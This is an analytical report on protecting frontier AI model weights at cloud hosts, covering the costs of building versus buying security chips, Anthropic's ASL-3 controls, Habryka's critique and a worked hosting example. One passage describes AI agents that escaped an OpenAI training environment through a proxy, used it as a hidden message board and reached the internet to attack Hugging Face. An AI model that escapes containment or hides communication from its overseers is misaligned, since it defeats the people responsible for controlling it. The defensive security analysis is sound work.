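| Try to reach the second account, other servers' BMCs and the network card's controls | Developer | No connection | Open management networks, missing private networks and an exposed card |
| List every machine visible on the back network | Developer | Only the developer's own machines | The cluster that revealed 532 machines and connections |
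| Request the second account's monitoring records and storage volumes | Developer | The system refuses both requests | The all-powerful monitoring credential; loose storage permissions |
| Identify any server or Kubernetes control software shared with other customers | Provider shows its design | None | The shared cluster that let testers run commands in another account |
| List every key and account that lets the provider's staff log in | Provider, with the developer checking the servers | No single key opens every server; each login needs approval | The provider with one key for its whole cluster |
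| Follow one server from its last customer to the next | Provider demonstrates it | Clean drives, memory, firmware and network card | Machines that changed hands without a fresh installation |
| Inspect the building with the engineers who run it | Both | They can explain and demonstrate who is able to open a rack | Wendell's account of poor physical security knowledge |

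## Comparing the cost of building and buying

Most of the faults SemiAnalysis found would cost little to fix. Designing security hardware costs far more, and hyperscalers' supporters argue that only a company with millions of servers can spread the expense thinly enough.

### The break-even formula

Suppose a neocloud puts one DPU in each server. It can buy the card at a price p, or design its own and pay a factory m for each copy. The in-house programme also costs a fixed sum F every year, for engineers, design software and test chips, no matter how many cards it produces. Building is cheaper when

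servers per year > F / (p − m)

If F is $100 million and the neocloud's own card costs $1,500 less than a bought one, the break-even point is about 67,000 servers a year.

Amazon is far above that point. It had more than 20 million Nitro chips in use by 2023, about ten years after it began designing them, according to GeekWire. That averages two million a year, so a $100 million programme would add $50 to the cost of each chip. A neocloud that installs 50,000 cards a year would pay $2,000 per card before manufacturing costs.

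The table shows how the break-even point changes with the two inputs, both of which are assumptions.

| Yearly cost of the programme | Saving of $500 a card | Saving of $1,500 a card | Saving of $5,000 a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 100,000 servers | 33,000 servers | 10,000 servers |
| $100 million | 200,000 servers | 67,000 servers | 20,000 servers |
| $250 million | 500,000 servers | 167,000 servers | 50,000 servers |

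The highest figure is fifty times the lowest, so the result depends heavily on what a chip programme and a card really cost.

### What chip programmes have cost

Amazon bought Annapurna Labs for $350 million in 2015, according to Fortune (2025). *Amazon's chip deal highlights new exit ramp for silicon startups*, by Abbott and Bizo, describes such purchases as a way to acquire a chip design team. Its main example is Apple, which paid $278 million in 2008 for P.A. Semi and its 150 engineers. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, a team that size costs $60 million a year, which is more than half of the assumed F.

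Microsoft bought Fungible in January 2023 for a reported $190 million (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft acquires data center chip startup Fungible*, 2023). The price was low because Fungible had struggled to sell its DPU. Patel (2022), in *Fungible DPUs Are Dead*, partly blames the company's choice of MIPS, a less common type of processor that made it hard to write software for the card. Fungible had raised more than $300 million since 2015 according to Blocks and Files, or more than $370 million according to Patel. Either total works out at $40–50 million a year.

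A DPU company is worth much more once its product is selling. In April 2022, AMD agreed to buy Pensando for about $1.9 billion (AMD, 2022), ten times what Microsoft paid for Fungible. Yet Pensando had raised only $313 million and had been shipping cards in volume since 2019, according to Wheeler's *AMD Adds DPUs With Pensando Buy*. AMD's price included a finished product and its customers, whereas a neocloud building a DPU for its own use needs only the team and the design.

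Estimates for designing a single chip vary even more. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (mid-2022) reports that several startups had created advanced chips for $50–75 million each, including software, using the 7-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. More than $10 million of that goes on the mask set, the stencils a factory uses to print a particular design.

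At the other extreme, the consultancy IBS estimated around 2023 that a large 2-nanometre chip would cost $725 million to design. Shilov explains in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* that this figure assumes the company has no earlier designs and develops everything itself. Startups license most of the parts and design only what makes their chip different. A network card also doesn't need the newest process, since Pensando's second chip used a 7-nanometre one.

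An F of $100 million is therefore reasonable for a permanent team that produces a new card every few years. The table's $250 million is close to the yearly cost of the IBS estimate spread over three years.

The price of a bought card is harder to establish because large buyers negotiate privately, and the best public evidence is indirect. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) advised new GPU clouds to save money on a standard server with eight H100 GPUs by replacing its two BlueField-3 cards with ordinary network adapters, choosing a cheaper CPU and halving the memory. These changes cut the price from $270,000 to $256,400. Replacing the two cards accounted for only part of that $13,600 saving, so each BlueField-3 must have cost less than $6,800 more than an ordinary adapter, though Patel and Nishball note that it cost more than a 54-core CPU.

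A saving of $1,500 fits within that limit. The standard server also had two cards, not one, and a neocloud buying such servers would break even at 33,000.

The advice to drop the cards now looks risky because CoreWeave relies on BlueField to separate tenants on bare-metal servers. Patel and Nishball had reasoned that a neocloud often rents out such servers, which need no network virtualisation. A small neocloud that wants to save 5% on each server is much more likely to leave out security hardware than to design its own.

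### A programme that loses money can still be affordable

For a neocloud that spends $20 billion a year on hardware, a $100 million programme is 0.5% of the budget. If a server costs $400,000, the neocloud can buy 50,000 a year, fewer than the 67,000 needed to break even. Its own cards would save it $75 million, so the programme would lose $25 million a year, or $500 per server. Because GPU servers are so expensive, the neocloud buys too few to break even, but the extra $500 adds only about 0.1% to the cost of each.

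The formula also leaves out revenue. In *How Much Will That Chip Cost?*, an older Semiconductor Engineering article, the chip executive Drew Wingard argues that an expensive chip can be a bargain for a company that sells the whole product, if the chip raises sales. Better security could likewise raise a neocloud's revenue. An eight-GPU server rented all year at $3 per GPU-hour earns about $210,000. If customers paid 1% more for better protection, 50,000 of these servers would bring in an extra $105 million a year, enough to pay for the whole programme.

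It is unclear whether customers would pay for security. In 2025 Nanos and colleagues found that CoreWeave could charge 10–15% more than competitors such as Nebius and Crusoe. In negotiations with large customers, however, the main justification for the higher price was monitoring that keeps long training runs going. Some expert users complained that CoreWeave's security restrictions took away standard tools.

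Buying also has fixed costs, because a neocloud with purchased cards still needs engineers to write control software, test updates and read attestation reports. If that takes 50 people at $400,000 a year each, the neocloud pays $20 million a year whether it builds or buys. Building then adds only the other $80 million of F, which lowers the break-even point to about 53,000 servers.

Other costs and benefits favour hyperscalers. A DPU takes over work from the CPU, so a general cloud can rent out the CPU cores it frees. Patel and Nishball point out that this is worth little to a GPU cloud because its customers barely use the CPUs. Amazon's chip designers also went on to make the Graviton and Trainium processors. Schultz reports in *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies* that Amazon's chip business had annualised revenue of more than $25 billion by the second quarter of 2026.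 A neocloud that designed only a security card would have no such business to help cover the cost.

### What neoclouds can pay for

The largest neoclouds now spend more than the $20 billion in this example, though their totals include buildings and power as well as hardware. CoreWeave expects capital spending of $37–39 billion in 2026 (Dina, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, 2026). Nebius expects about $27 billion in 2026 and $40–45 billion in 2027 (Yicai, *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%*, 2026). A $100 million programme would be less than 0.4% of either company's 2026 spending.

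The programme's cost looks larger next to CoreWeave's profits. At $25 million a quarter, it would take 12% of the company's operating income for the third quarter of 2026, which was $207 million. CoreWeave also owed $846 million in interest that quarter and made a net loss of $709 million. A year of the programme would cost $100 million, about as much as 11 days of that interest.

Borrowing for a security chip would also be harder than borrowing for GPUs. CoreWeave had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September 2026, and yields on some of its bonds had recently passed 16%, according to *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026). Dina reports that a planned loan tied to customer contracts might cost only 7–7.5%. Lenders accept the lower rate because a customer has already agreed to pay for the servers. They would have no such assurance with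 an experimental security chip, so the money would probably have to come from revenue or new shares.

Even so, the interest rate wouldn't determine whether building or buying costs less. A neocloud that spent $100 million a year for three years before it had a working card would owe about $51 million in interest at 16%, compared with $21 million at 7%.

Building makes no sense for small neoclouds. Patel and Nishball's example of a typical new cluster has 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers, which cost about $35 million in 2024. One year of the chip programme would cost almost three times as much.

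### Time, engineers and access to GPUs

The largest neoclouds are short of time more than money. Amazon's James Hamilton met Annapurna's co-founder Nafea Bshara in autumn 2013, and Nitro has underpinned every new type of AWS server since the beginning of 2018. That took Amazon more than four years, even with an experienced team and an earlier Nitro chip that it had adapted from a Cavium design. A neocloud that started in January 2027 and worked at the same pace would finish in 2031, when it would probably have already replaced the servers it wanted to protect.

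Bshara told GeekWire that a bug in a manufactured chip causes a nine-month delay, because the factory has to produce a new version. Experienced companies make such mistakes repeatedly. SemiAnalysis reports that Intel first switched on its Ice Lake server chip in December 2018 but launched it only in April 2021, after six revisions. Similar delays had ended chip projects at Meta and Microsoft by mid-2022.

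A neocloud could save time by buying a struggling chip company, as Microsoft did with Fungible, but the engineers might not stay. Patel writes that many Fungible employees had accepted low pay in return for shares that ended up almost worthless. A buyer would have to give engineers in that position new reasons to stay.

AI may ease the shortage of engineers. Software and verification (checking that a design works before manufacture) made up $468 million of the $725 million IBS estimate. Much of that work is writing and checking code, which AI now does well, and Shilov notes that IBS assumed a company without AI design tools. A factory would still need months to produce each revised chip.

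Access to GPUs could be an even tighter limit. In 2024 Patel and Nishball reported a widespread belief that NVIDIA gave priority in GPU supply to customers who also bought its networking products. They offered no proof, but a neocloud can't rent out GPUs it doesn't get, so even a small chance of losing priority could cost it more than its own card would save. The card would also lack Astra, the feature that controls the back network in Vera Rubin servers, because Astra is part of NVIDIA's BlueField-4.

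Companies have options between designing a chip and buying a standard one. SemiAnalysis expected established companies to turn to "semi-custom" deals, where a chip maker such as Broadcom, Marvell or AMD adapts its design for one customer. Microsoft considered such a deal with Fungible before buying the company. A neocloud can also write its own software for a purchased card, as CoreWeave did, which gives it control over the rules without the nine-month delay caused by a bug in a custom chip.

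### Why hyperscalers may stay ahead

Hamilton argued in an internal paper in 2013 that Amazon should design its own chips. "If we're not building a chip, we lose control to innovate," he recalled thinking. Ten years later, Dave Brown, the head of EC2, gave GeekWire an example of that control, saying that Amazon's engineers can trace any fault down to the hardware because the company owns the whole design of its Trainium AI chips.

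This advantage is growing as more frontier work moves to hyperscalers' chips. Schultz reports that Anthropic has committed to use up to five gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and OpenAI two gigawatts from 2027. A neocloud with its own DPU would still depend on NVIDIA to repair its GPUs.

Hyperscalers also have more influence over what their suppliers make. CoreWeave spends enough for NVIDIA to consider its requests, but it has few other places to buy GPUs. Google and Amazon can move some of their work to their own processors if NVIDIA refuses to add a security feature, which gives NVIDIA a reason to agree.

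A neocloud can buy some early access to fixes through chip makers' early-warning programmes. But to help find the flaws itself, as Google did with Skyfall and DDRop, it would need a research group that chip makers and universities want to work with, which takes years to build.

The size of hyperscalers' security teams is a weaker argument for a lasting gap. A team of 200 specialists at $400,000 each costs $80 million a year. Amazon can spread that over millions of servers, but a large neocloud can afford it too, since it is only 0.4% of a $20 billion hardware budget. Finding 200 people with the right experience would be harder, and they would see fewer attacks than a team that protects millions of customers.

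### Why the gap may close

NVIDIA and AMD can spread the cost of a card over even more buyers than a hyperscaler can. When AMD bought Pensando, the startup's customers included IBM Cloud, Oracle Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Microsoft was therefore buying DPUs from an outside supplier less than a year before it bought a DPU company.

However, a card for everyone has to suit many customers. Wingard argues that this forces companies that make only chips to "overdesign" them, so a company that designs chips for its own product can do it more cheaply. The extra features can also weaken security.

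Open designs remove some of the duplicated work. Any chip maker can use Caliptra instead of inventing its own root of trust, and NVIDIA's free control software does much of what CoreWeave had to write for itself. Both reduce the number of engineers a neocloud needs, though neither fully replaces a hyperscaler's system.

Oxide Computer, a Californian startup that sells complete racks of servers, shows how much a small company can do without designing a chip. It bought an ordinary microcontroller (a small, cheap processor) from the Dutch manufacturer NXP and built its root of trust around it. It also replaced the usual BMC with a simpler controller of its own. Its engineers wrote Hubris, a small operating system for both parts, and published the code. They could leave out features they didn't need, and they can fix most of their firmware without waiting for a server maker.

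Oxide still depends on NXP for the code permanently built into the microcontroller. Oxide's engineers found security flaws in that code. Oxide could work around such flaws, but only NXP could correct them in the silicon.

Oxide also designs its own circuit boards, so it decides what the root of trust is connected to. Most neoclouds buy finished GPU servers and would need a manufacturer's help to do the same. Oxide's racks are built for general computing on AMD CPUs, so in a GPU server the same design would protect startup and management but not the weights inside NVIDIA's chips. Oxide's approach is still realistic for a neocloud that wants control over its firmware and can't wait for custom silicon.

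Neoclouds also have less to secure. A neocloud that rents out whole servers, as CoreWeave does, never has to divide a machine between customers. A general cloud has to protect everything from small virtual machines to databases, on hardware of many ages. With only a few server models, a neocloud can keep a short list of approved firmware and test an update on nearly every configuration it owns, but one flaw may affect the whole fleet at once.

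CoreWeave has simplified its staffing in a similar way. In 2025 all its data-center technicians were employees who owned shares in the company, and unlike most neoclouds, it didn't rent out other companies' GPUs. As a result, fewer outside firms have workers who could open a rack. An employee can still take a bribe, but CoreWeave can choose, train and supervise everyone with access.

### A supplier that also invests in its customers

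NVIDIA sells neoclouds their GPUs, DPUs and much of their networking equipment, and it invests in several of these companies. Wheatley reports that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, expects most of the company's capital for 2027 to come from customers' advance payments and from hardware partners such as NVIDIA.

NVIDIA both supplies and invests in neoclouds, which could improve their security. If someone stole a frontier model from a neocloud, other developers might move to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, and NVIDIA would lose sales and the value of its investment. NVIDIA therefore has good reason to give neoclouds free control software and help them configure their GPUs.

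A neocloud that needs NVIDIA's chips and money is badly placed to criticise NVIDIA's security. It may hesitate to publicise a flaw, demand a faster fix or try AMD's alternative to NVIDIA's BlueField card. It also can't easily tell whether NVIDIA recommends BlueField because it is the safest choice or because NVIDIA sells it. Outside checks don't fully solve this problem. CoreWeave hires Eclypsium to scan its firmware, but Eclypsium belongs to NVIDIA's start-up programme.

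Technical dependence on NVIDIA is a separate risk. An attacker who corrupted NVIDIA's process for signing firmware could affect both the GPU and the card meant to contain a compromised server. A neocloud could reduce this risk by using AMD's DPU or a root of trust from another company, but this would take more integration work and might worsen its relationship with NVIDIA. Hyperscalers depend on NVIDIA's GPUs too, but their own cards would still work as a separate barrier.

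Customers who pay in advance also have influence over a GPU cloud's security spending. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November 2026 results. If those customers insisted that it spend 1% of the money on security hardware, the roughly $90 million would nearly cover a year of the $100 million programme.

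## Dividing control between the model developer and the host

A developer that doubts its host can take over much of the security work by renting bare-metal servers, running its own operating system and security software on them, keeping the encryption keys, and giving the host as little access as possible. The developer still depends on the host, but it matters less who designed the host's security hardware.

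Frontier developers already rent from neoclouds in this way. Nanos and colleagues report that AI labs' security chiefs now take part in the negotiations, because every new host brings subcontractors that need vetting. The contracts are private, so the best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has described its own controls in some detail.

### What the host still has to do

Developers generally limit the host to read-only access, so its staff can see, for example, that a GPU is reporting errors, but can't change anything in the developer's systems. This restricts accounts in the developer's software, but not the BMC, which can restart the server with a different operating system, or a technician with a key to the rack.

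| Duty | Why it stays with the host | What the developer can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Building | The host or its landlord employs the guards | A list of everyone who can open a rack, and two people present whenever someone does |
| Hardware repair | Only people on site can replace parts | An explanation of each repair before the developer releases keys to the server again |
| BMC | The host needs it to restart and diagnose servers | A log of every command, and no route to it from other tenants |
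| Firmware | The manufacturer signs it and the host installs it | Deadlines for urgent fixes, and signed measurements after each update |
| Disposal | The host owns the hardware | Destruction of failed drives on site |

Hardware disposal is the easiest duty for the developer to make safe. GPU memory loses its contents without power, and a thief can't read the weights on a discarded drive if the developer encrypted them and kept the key elsewhere.

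Control of the building is the hardest to divide. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers physical attacks, but its examples are office break-ins and coercion of employees, not data-center intrusions. In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for data-center physical security and for the security of its computing platforms, because it is building its own data centers and deploying more bare-metal servers. Its target date is July 2027.

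### Controls that travel with the developer

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for a set of protections against the theft and misuse of its models. The company introduced them in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, along with more than 100 new security controls. Several of these controls work on any host's servers.

**Limits on outgoing data** slow theft because the weights are so large. Suppose a server sends out 10,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, or 40 kilobytes per second. If the developer caps the server at twice that rate, a thief using all the spare capacity would need about 19 months to copy a two-terabyte model. But a thief who controls 1,000 such servers could copy a different piece from each and finish in 14 hours. Capping the whole cluster at 5% above its normal traffic would lengthen this to about 12 days.

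Anthropic described its limits on outbound data as preliminary, and expected to lower them until a thief would struggle to copy the weights before anyone noticed. Such limits are harder to apply to training because a cluster may have to send complete snapshots of the model to other sites. The developer's limits also don't apply to a host administrator who copies memory through the BMC, so the host needs a similar limit on its management network.

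**Requiring a second person to approve access** protects against a dishonest employee or a stolen account. An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission, which expires automatically. A contract can require the same of the host's staff, with someone at the developer giving the second approval.

**Signed code** makes it harder to slip in a program that leaks the weights. Anthropic requires signatures on changes to the code repositories that hold weights or security systems, and extra reviews for some changes. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes a further check for the program that decrypts the weights. The developer and the host can each compile it from the same source code and confirm that the results are identical. The program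 contains no secrets and can load many different models, so one careful audit can serve several hosts.

**Keys released only after attestation** keep the weights encrypted until a server has proved what it is running. Much depends on where the developer puts the key service:

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The host's own key service | Convenient, and often already able to check attestation | The host can technically decrypt the weights; so can a thief who takes over the developer's cloud account and edits the access rules |
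| The developer's own machines | The host can't change the rules, and one service can cover every host | The developer has to build it securely and check attestation reports correctly |
| Inside the protected machine | The key never leaves the hardware that uses it | Difficult to build, partly because a restart can erase the key |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring the last of these. For SL3, the developer's own machines look like the better choice.

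The developer can also keep the service offline except when a server needs to load the model. The developer has to withdraw permission from old versions of the decryption program, since an attacker could otherwise start a version with a known flaw and still pass the check. Without confidential computing, the host may still be able to read the weights once they are in memory.

Decoys are a cheaper safeguard. In 2024 Anthropic planned to install fake model weights that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so that any access would raise an alarm. A developer could leave decoys in each host's storage to catch curious staff as well as intruders.

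Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This could detect tampering of the kind Eclypsium demonstrated, but not a thief who only copies the weights.

### When the developer is the weak party

Taking control from the host helps only if the developer is better at security than the host. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security and related roles. A small AI company that rents bare metal may have nobody who can run a key service or investigate a suspicious restart, and would probably be safer using a good host's managed service.

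Large developers make mistakes too. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped from a closed training environment at OpenAI. Nanos and colleagues trace the escape to a proxy, a server that passed approved software packages into the environment. In May, one agent found that it could leave files on the proxy, and other agents began to use the proxy as a message board. On May 26 the agents got through it to the internet. OpenAI discovered this on July 4, after the agents had overloaded the proxy, and repaired it. Within four days the agents had the message board running again.

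The flaw was in software that OpenAI itself ran. A network card outside the agents' reach could have blocked the traffic, but only if its rules were stricter than the proxy's. This is a good reason for the host to enforce a separate limit on outgoing data, even when the developer trusts its own.

### Habryka's charge against Anthropic

Anthropic required the partners that host its models to have security controls equivalent to its own. The ASL-3 report lists multi-factor login, code review by several people, role-based access, integrity checks, separation from other systems, insider threat protections, audit logs, penetration tests, and approval for access to deployed models. A developer could copy this list into a contract but would have to add detail. "Insider threat protections" could mean a design with no administrator login or an annual training video, and the list doesn't mention BMCs,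 firmware or racks.

Later in 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that such controls couldn't be enough. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, he wrote that a model's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them, and concluded that Anthropic was probably breaching its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks.

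Habryka's argument is based on the version of the policy then in force, in which Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights and listed corporate espionage teams among those attackers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude and also develop their own AI models. A senior executive at any of them could send a team to a server that holds Claude's unencrypted weights. Habryka also pointed out that Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference describes protections that ordinary cloud services lacked.

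Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every cloud it uses. Anthropic's main answer was that the threat was out of scope. On May 14, 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3, it had excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An executive at a host would fit this definition if "insider" includes employees of other companies.

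Habryka thought the exclusion plainly didn't cover hosts' staff, and the text supports that reading. The exclusion is in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and corporate espionage teams are a separate entry on the list. The record of past changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also justifies the exclusion on the grounds that only a "relatively small number of employees" might be able to steal a model. Habryka estimated that counting hosts' staff would bring the number of excluded people to 2,000 or 3,000, instead of the 50 to 100 that readers would expect. An Anthropic employee disagreed, and expected most of the people who met the definition to work at Anthropic.

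That employee later said instead that people at a host with physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights are in scope, and that Anthropic is well protected against them. If so, the company was keeping a more demanding promise than its first answer implied. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic doesn't publish its arrangements with particular hosts. Habryka therefore has the stronger argument about what the policy promised, but hasn't shown that the protections were inadequate.

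Other critics doubted that a host would ever try to steal a model, because the theft would be a serious crime and a company like Microsoft would lose far more if caught than it could gain from a rival's model. Habryka agreed that an attempt was unlikely, and estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider one worth the risk within a year. But executives sometimes take such risks, as Volkswagen's did when the company cheated on emissions tests.

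Critics also pointed out that hosts have guards, logs and vetting as well as encryption, and that some run clouds for classified US government information. Habryka, however, believed that Claude ran mainly in ordinary data centers. Guards and logs make a host more likely to catch a technician acting alone, but they are less reassuring when the technician is following orders from the guards' employer.

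### Why custom chips don't answer it

Amazon's Nitro cards can't settle this dispute because Amazon makes them, signs their firmware and employs the engineers who review it. However, any of those engineers might report an executive who demanded a malicious update.

A neocloud's management can't order NVIDIA or Intel to sign malicious firmware. If the neocloud uses confidential computing, its executives would need to exploit a processor flaw or physically attack the memory to reach the weights. They own or rent the building, so they could attempt the physical attack, but it takes more work than giving their own staff an order. Purchased chips may therefore protect a developer better against the host's management, while Nitro protects it better against a single administrator. Hyperscalers can combine the two, as Google did for Apple.

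Hosts also differ in how much they would gain from stealing weights. CoreWeave makes its money by renting out computing, so it would have less use for stolen weights than a company with its own frontier model, though some of its customers would want them. SpaceX develops Grok and hosts Anthropic, so Habryka's argument applies to it at least as strongly as to Amazon. Ownership can also change quickly in this industry, so a developer should have the right to leave if a competitor buys its host.

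### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and last changed it in July. The new version drops the list of attackers and the separate requirement for third-party environments. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as robust as ASL-3, so its demands on partners presumably continue. A designated officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy.

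Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but doesn't commit to meeting them alone. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends adding protection against insiders with the highest access, including the developer's chief executive.

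Under an exception to the recommendation for research models, companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, a developer using their clouds could follow the recommendation without protecting its weights from them. Habryka's charge of a broken promise would be harder to make against the current policy, mainly because the policy promises less.

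Anthropic publishes a risk report describing its protections every three to six months, and it has to report important departures from them. It is allowed to redact sensitive details, and its yearly outside compliance review covers procedures, not whether the security works. A hosting arrangement could therefore satisfy Anthropic's policy without any outsider having inspected it.

Anthropic's research plans give a better idea of what it considers difficult. *Previous goals* shows that in February 2026 the company considered studying confidential computing for the whole life of a model, from training onwards, but instead began two other projects, including a small prototype of a research environment cut off from outside networks. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it had tested the prototype and planned to run some inference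 in isolated environments soon, though it had left most of the matching physical security for later.

### Placing one model

Suppose a developer wants to serve a secret two-terabyte model on 10,000 rented NVIDIA GPUs and to withstand SL3 attackers, such as a crime syndicate that bribes an administrator. It has offers from a hyperscaler, a neocloud that installs fixes promptly and understands its own settings, and a cheaper neocloud that resembles the worst cases SemiAnalysis found. From any of them it needs the following:

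| Attacker | Purchases | Settings | Contract terms | Risk that no contract removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Whole servers; a network card that can enforce rules; preferably a separate back network | Card locked against the tenant; no default InfiniBand partition; BMCs unreachable | The right to test before loading weights and every few months afterwards; deadlines for fixes | An unknown flaw in shared equipment |
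| The host's staff, or a hacker with their access | GPU confidential computing; a key service on the developer's machines | Keys only for listed processors with current firmware; limits on outgoing data | The developer's approval for privileged logins; two people for firmware changes; prompt notice of break-ins | An unknown flaw in the processor; executives who ignore the contract |
| Someone with physical access | Locked cages, cameras and inspections | No keys after an unexplained shutdown | Two people at an open rack; control over the landlord's technicians; checks on delivery | Tampering that inspectors miss; a government that compels the host |

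The hyperscaler and the well-run neocloud should be about equally safe against other tenants, and the developer can test most of the settings itself. The weak neocloud could probably pass those tests too, since every provider SemiAnalysis tested fixed its faults within 90 days. The developer would then have to watch for the next bad update itself, even though it pays the host to do that.

Hyperscalers and neoclouds differ more in the access their own staff have. A hyperscaler whose design gives staff no way to log in already stops most administrators acting alone, and confidential computing would add protection that doesn't rely on the hyperscaler's honesty. At the well-run neocloud, where staff can log in, confidential computing is essential. It would add about $4–8 million a year to a rental bill of $263 million if the model writes long answers and the developer configures it well.

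At the weak neocloud, the same purchase could backfire. If the host is months late with a firmware fix, the developer's key service won't release the model's key, and the developer will be paying for servers it can't use. The developer would then be under pressure to relax the firmware check, which is its only protection against the flaw.

In principle, neither hyperscalers nor neoclouds have a decisive advantage in physical security. Hyperscalers have more experience, and some design their boards to make tampering harder. A neocloud may agree to more inspections, because one frontier developer can account for a large part of its income. A developer that rents an entire hall could also ask to post its own guards there. A weak neocloud's promises about rack security mean little if its staff can't explain who has the keys.

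If something goes wrong, the developer can stop releasing keys within minutes, even when its contract requires 90 days' notice. But servers already running the model keep the weights in memory until someone shuts them down, and a thief who has copied the weights no longer needs the key.

The weak neocloud would have to be very cheap to be worth considering. A 20% discount would save $53 million a year. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, that saving outweighs the added risk only when the weak host raises the yearly chance of theft by less than about five percentage points. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, and the calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do to others with a dangerous model.

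The developer could reasonably serve this model from the well-run neocloud, provided that confidential mode works across all the GPUs in each copy and the host accepts the terms in the table. It should hesitate to train the next model there. Confidential mode slows training much more than it slows serving long answers, so the developer might leave it off and rely only on the neocloud's login rules to keep administrators away from the weights. A hyperscaler with no administrator login is safer for training, unless the developer fears the hyperscaler itself more than any other attacker.
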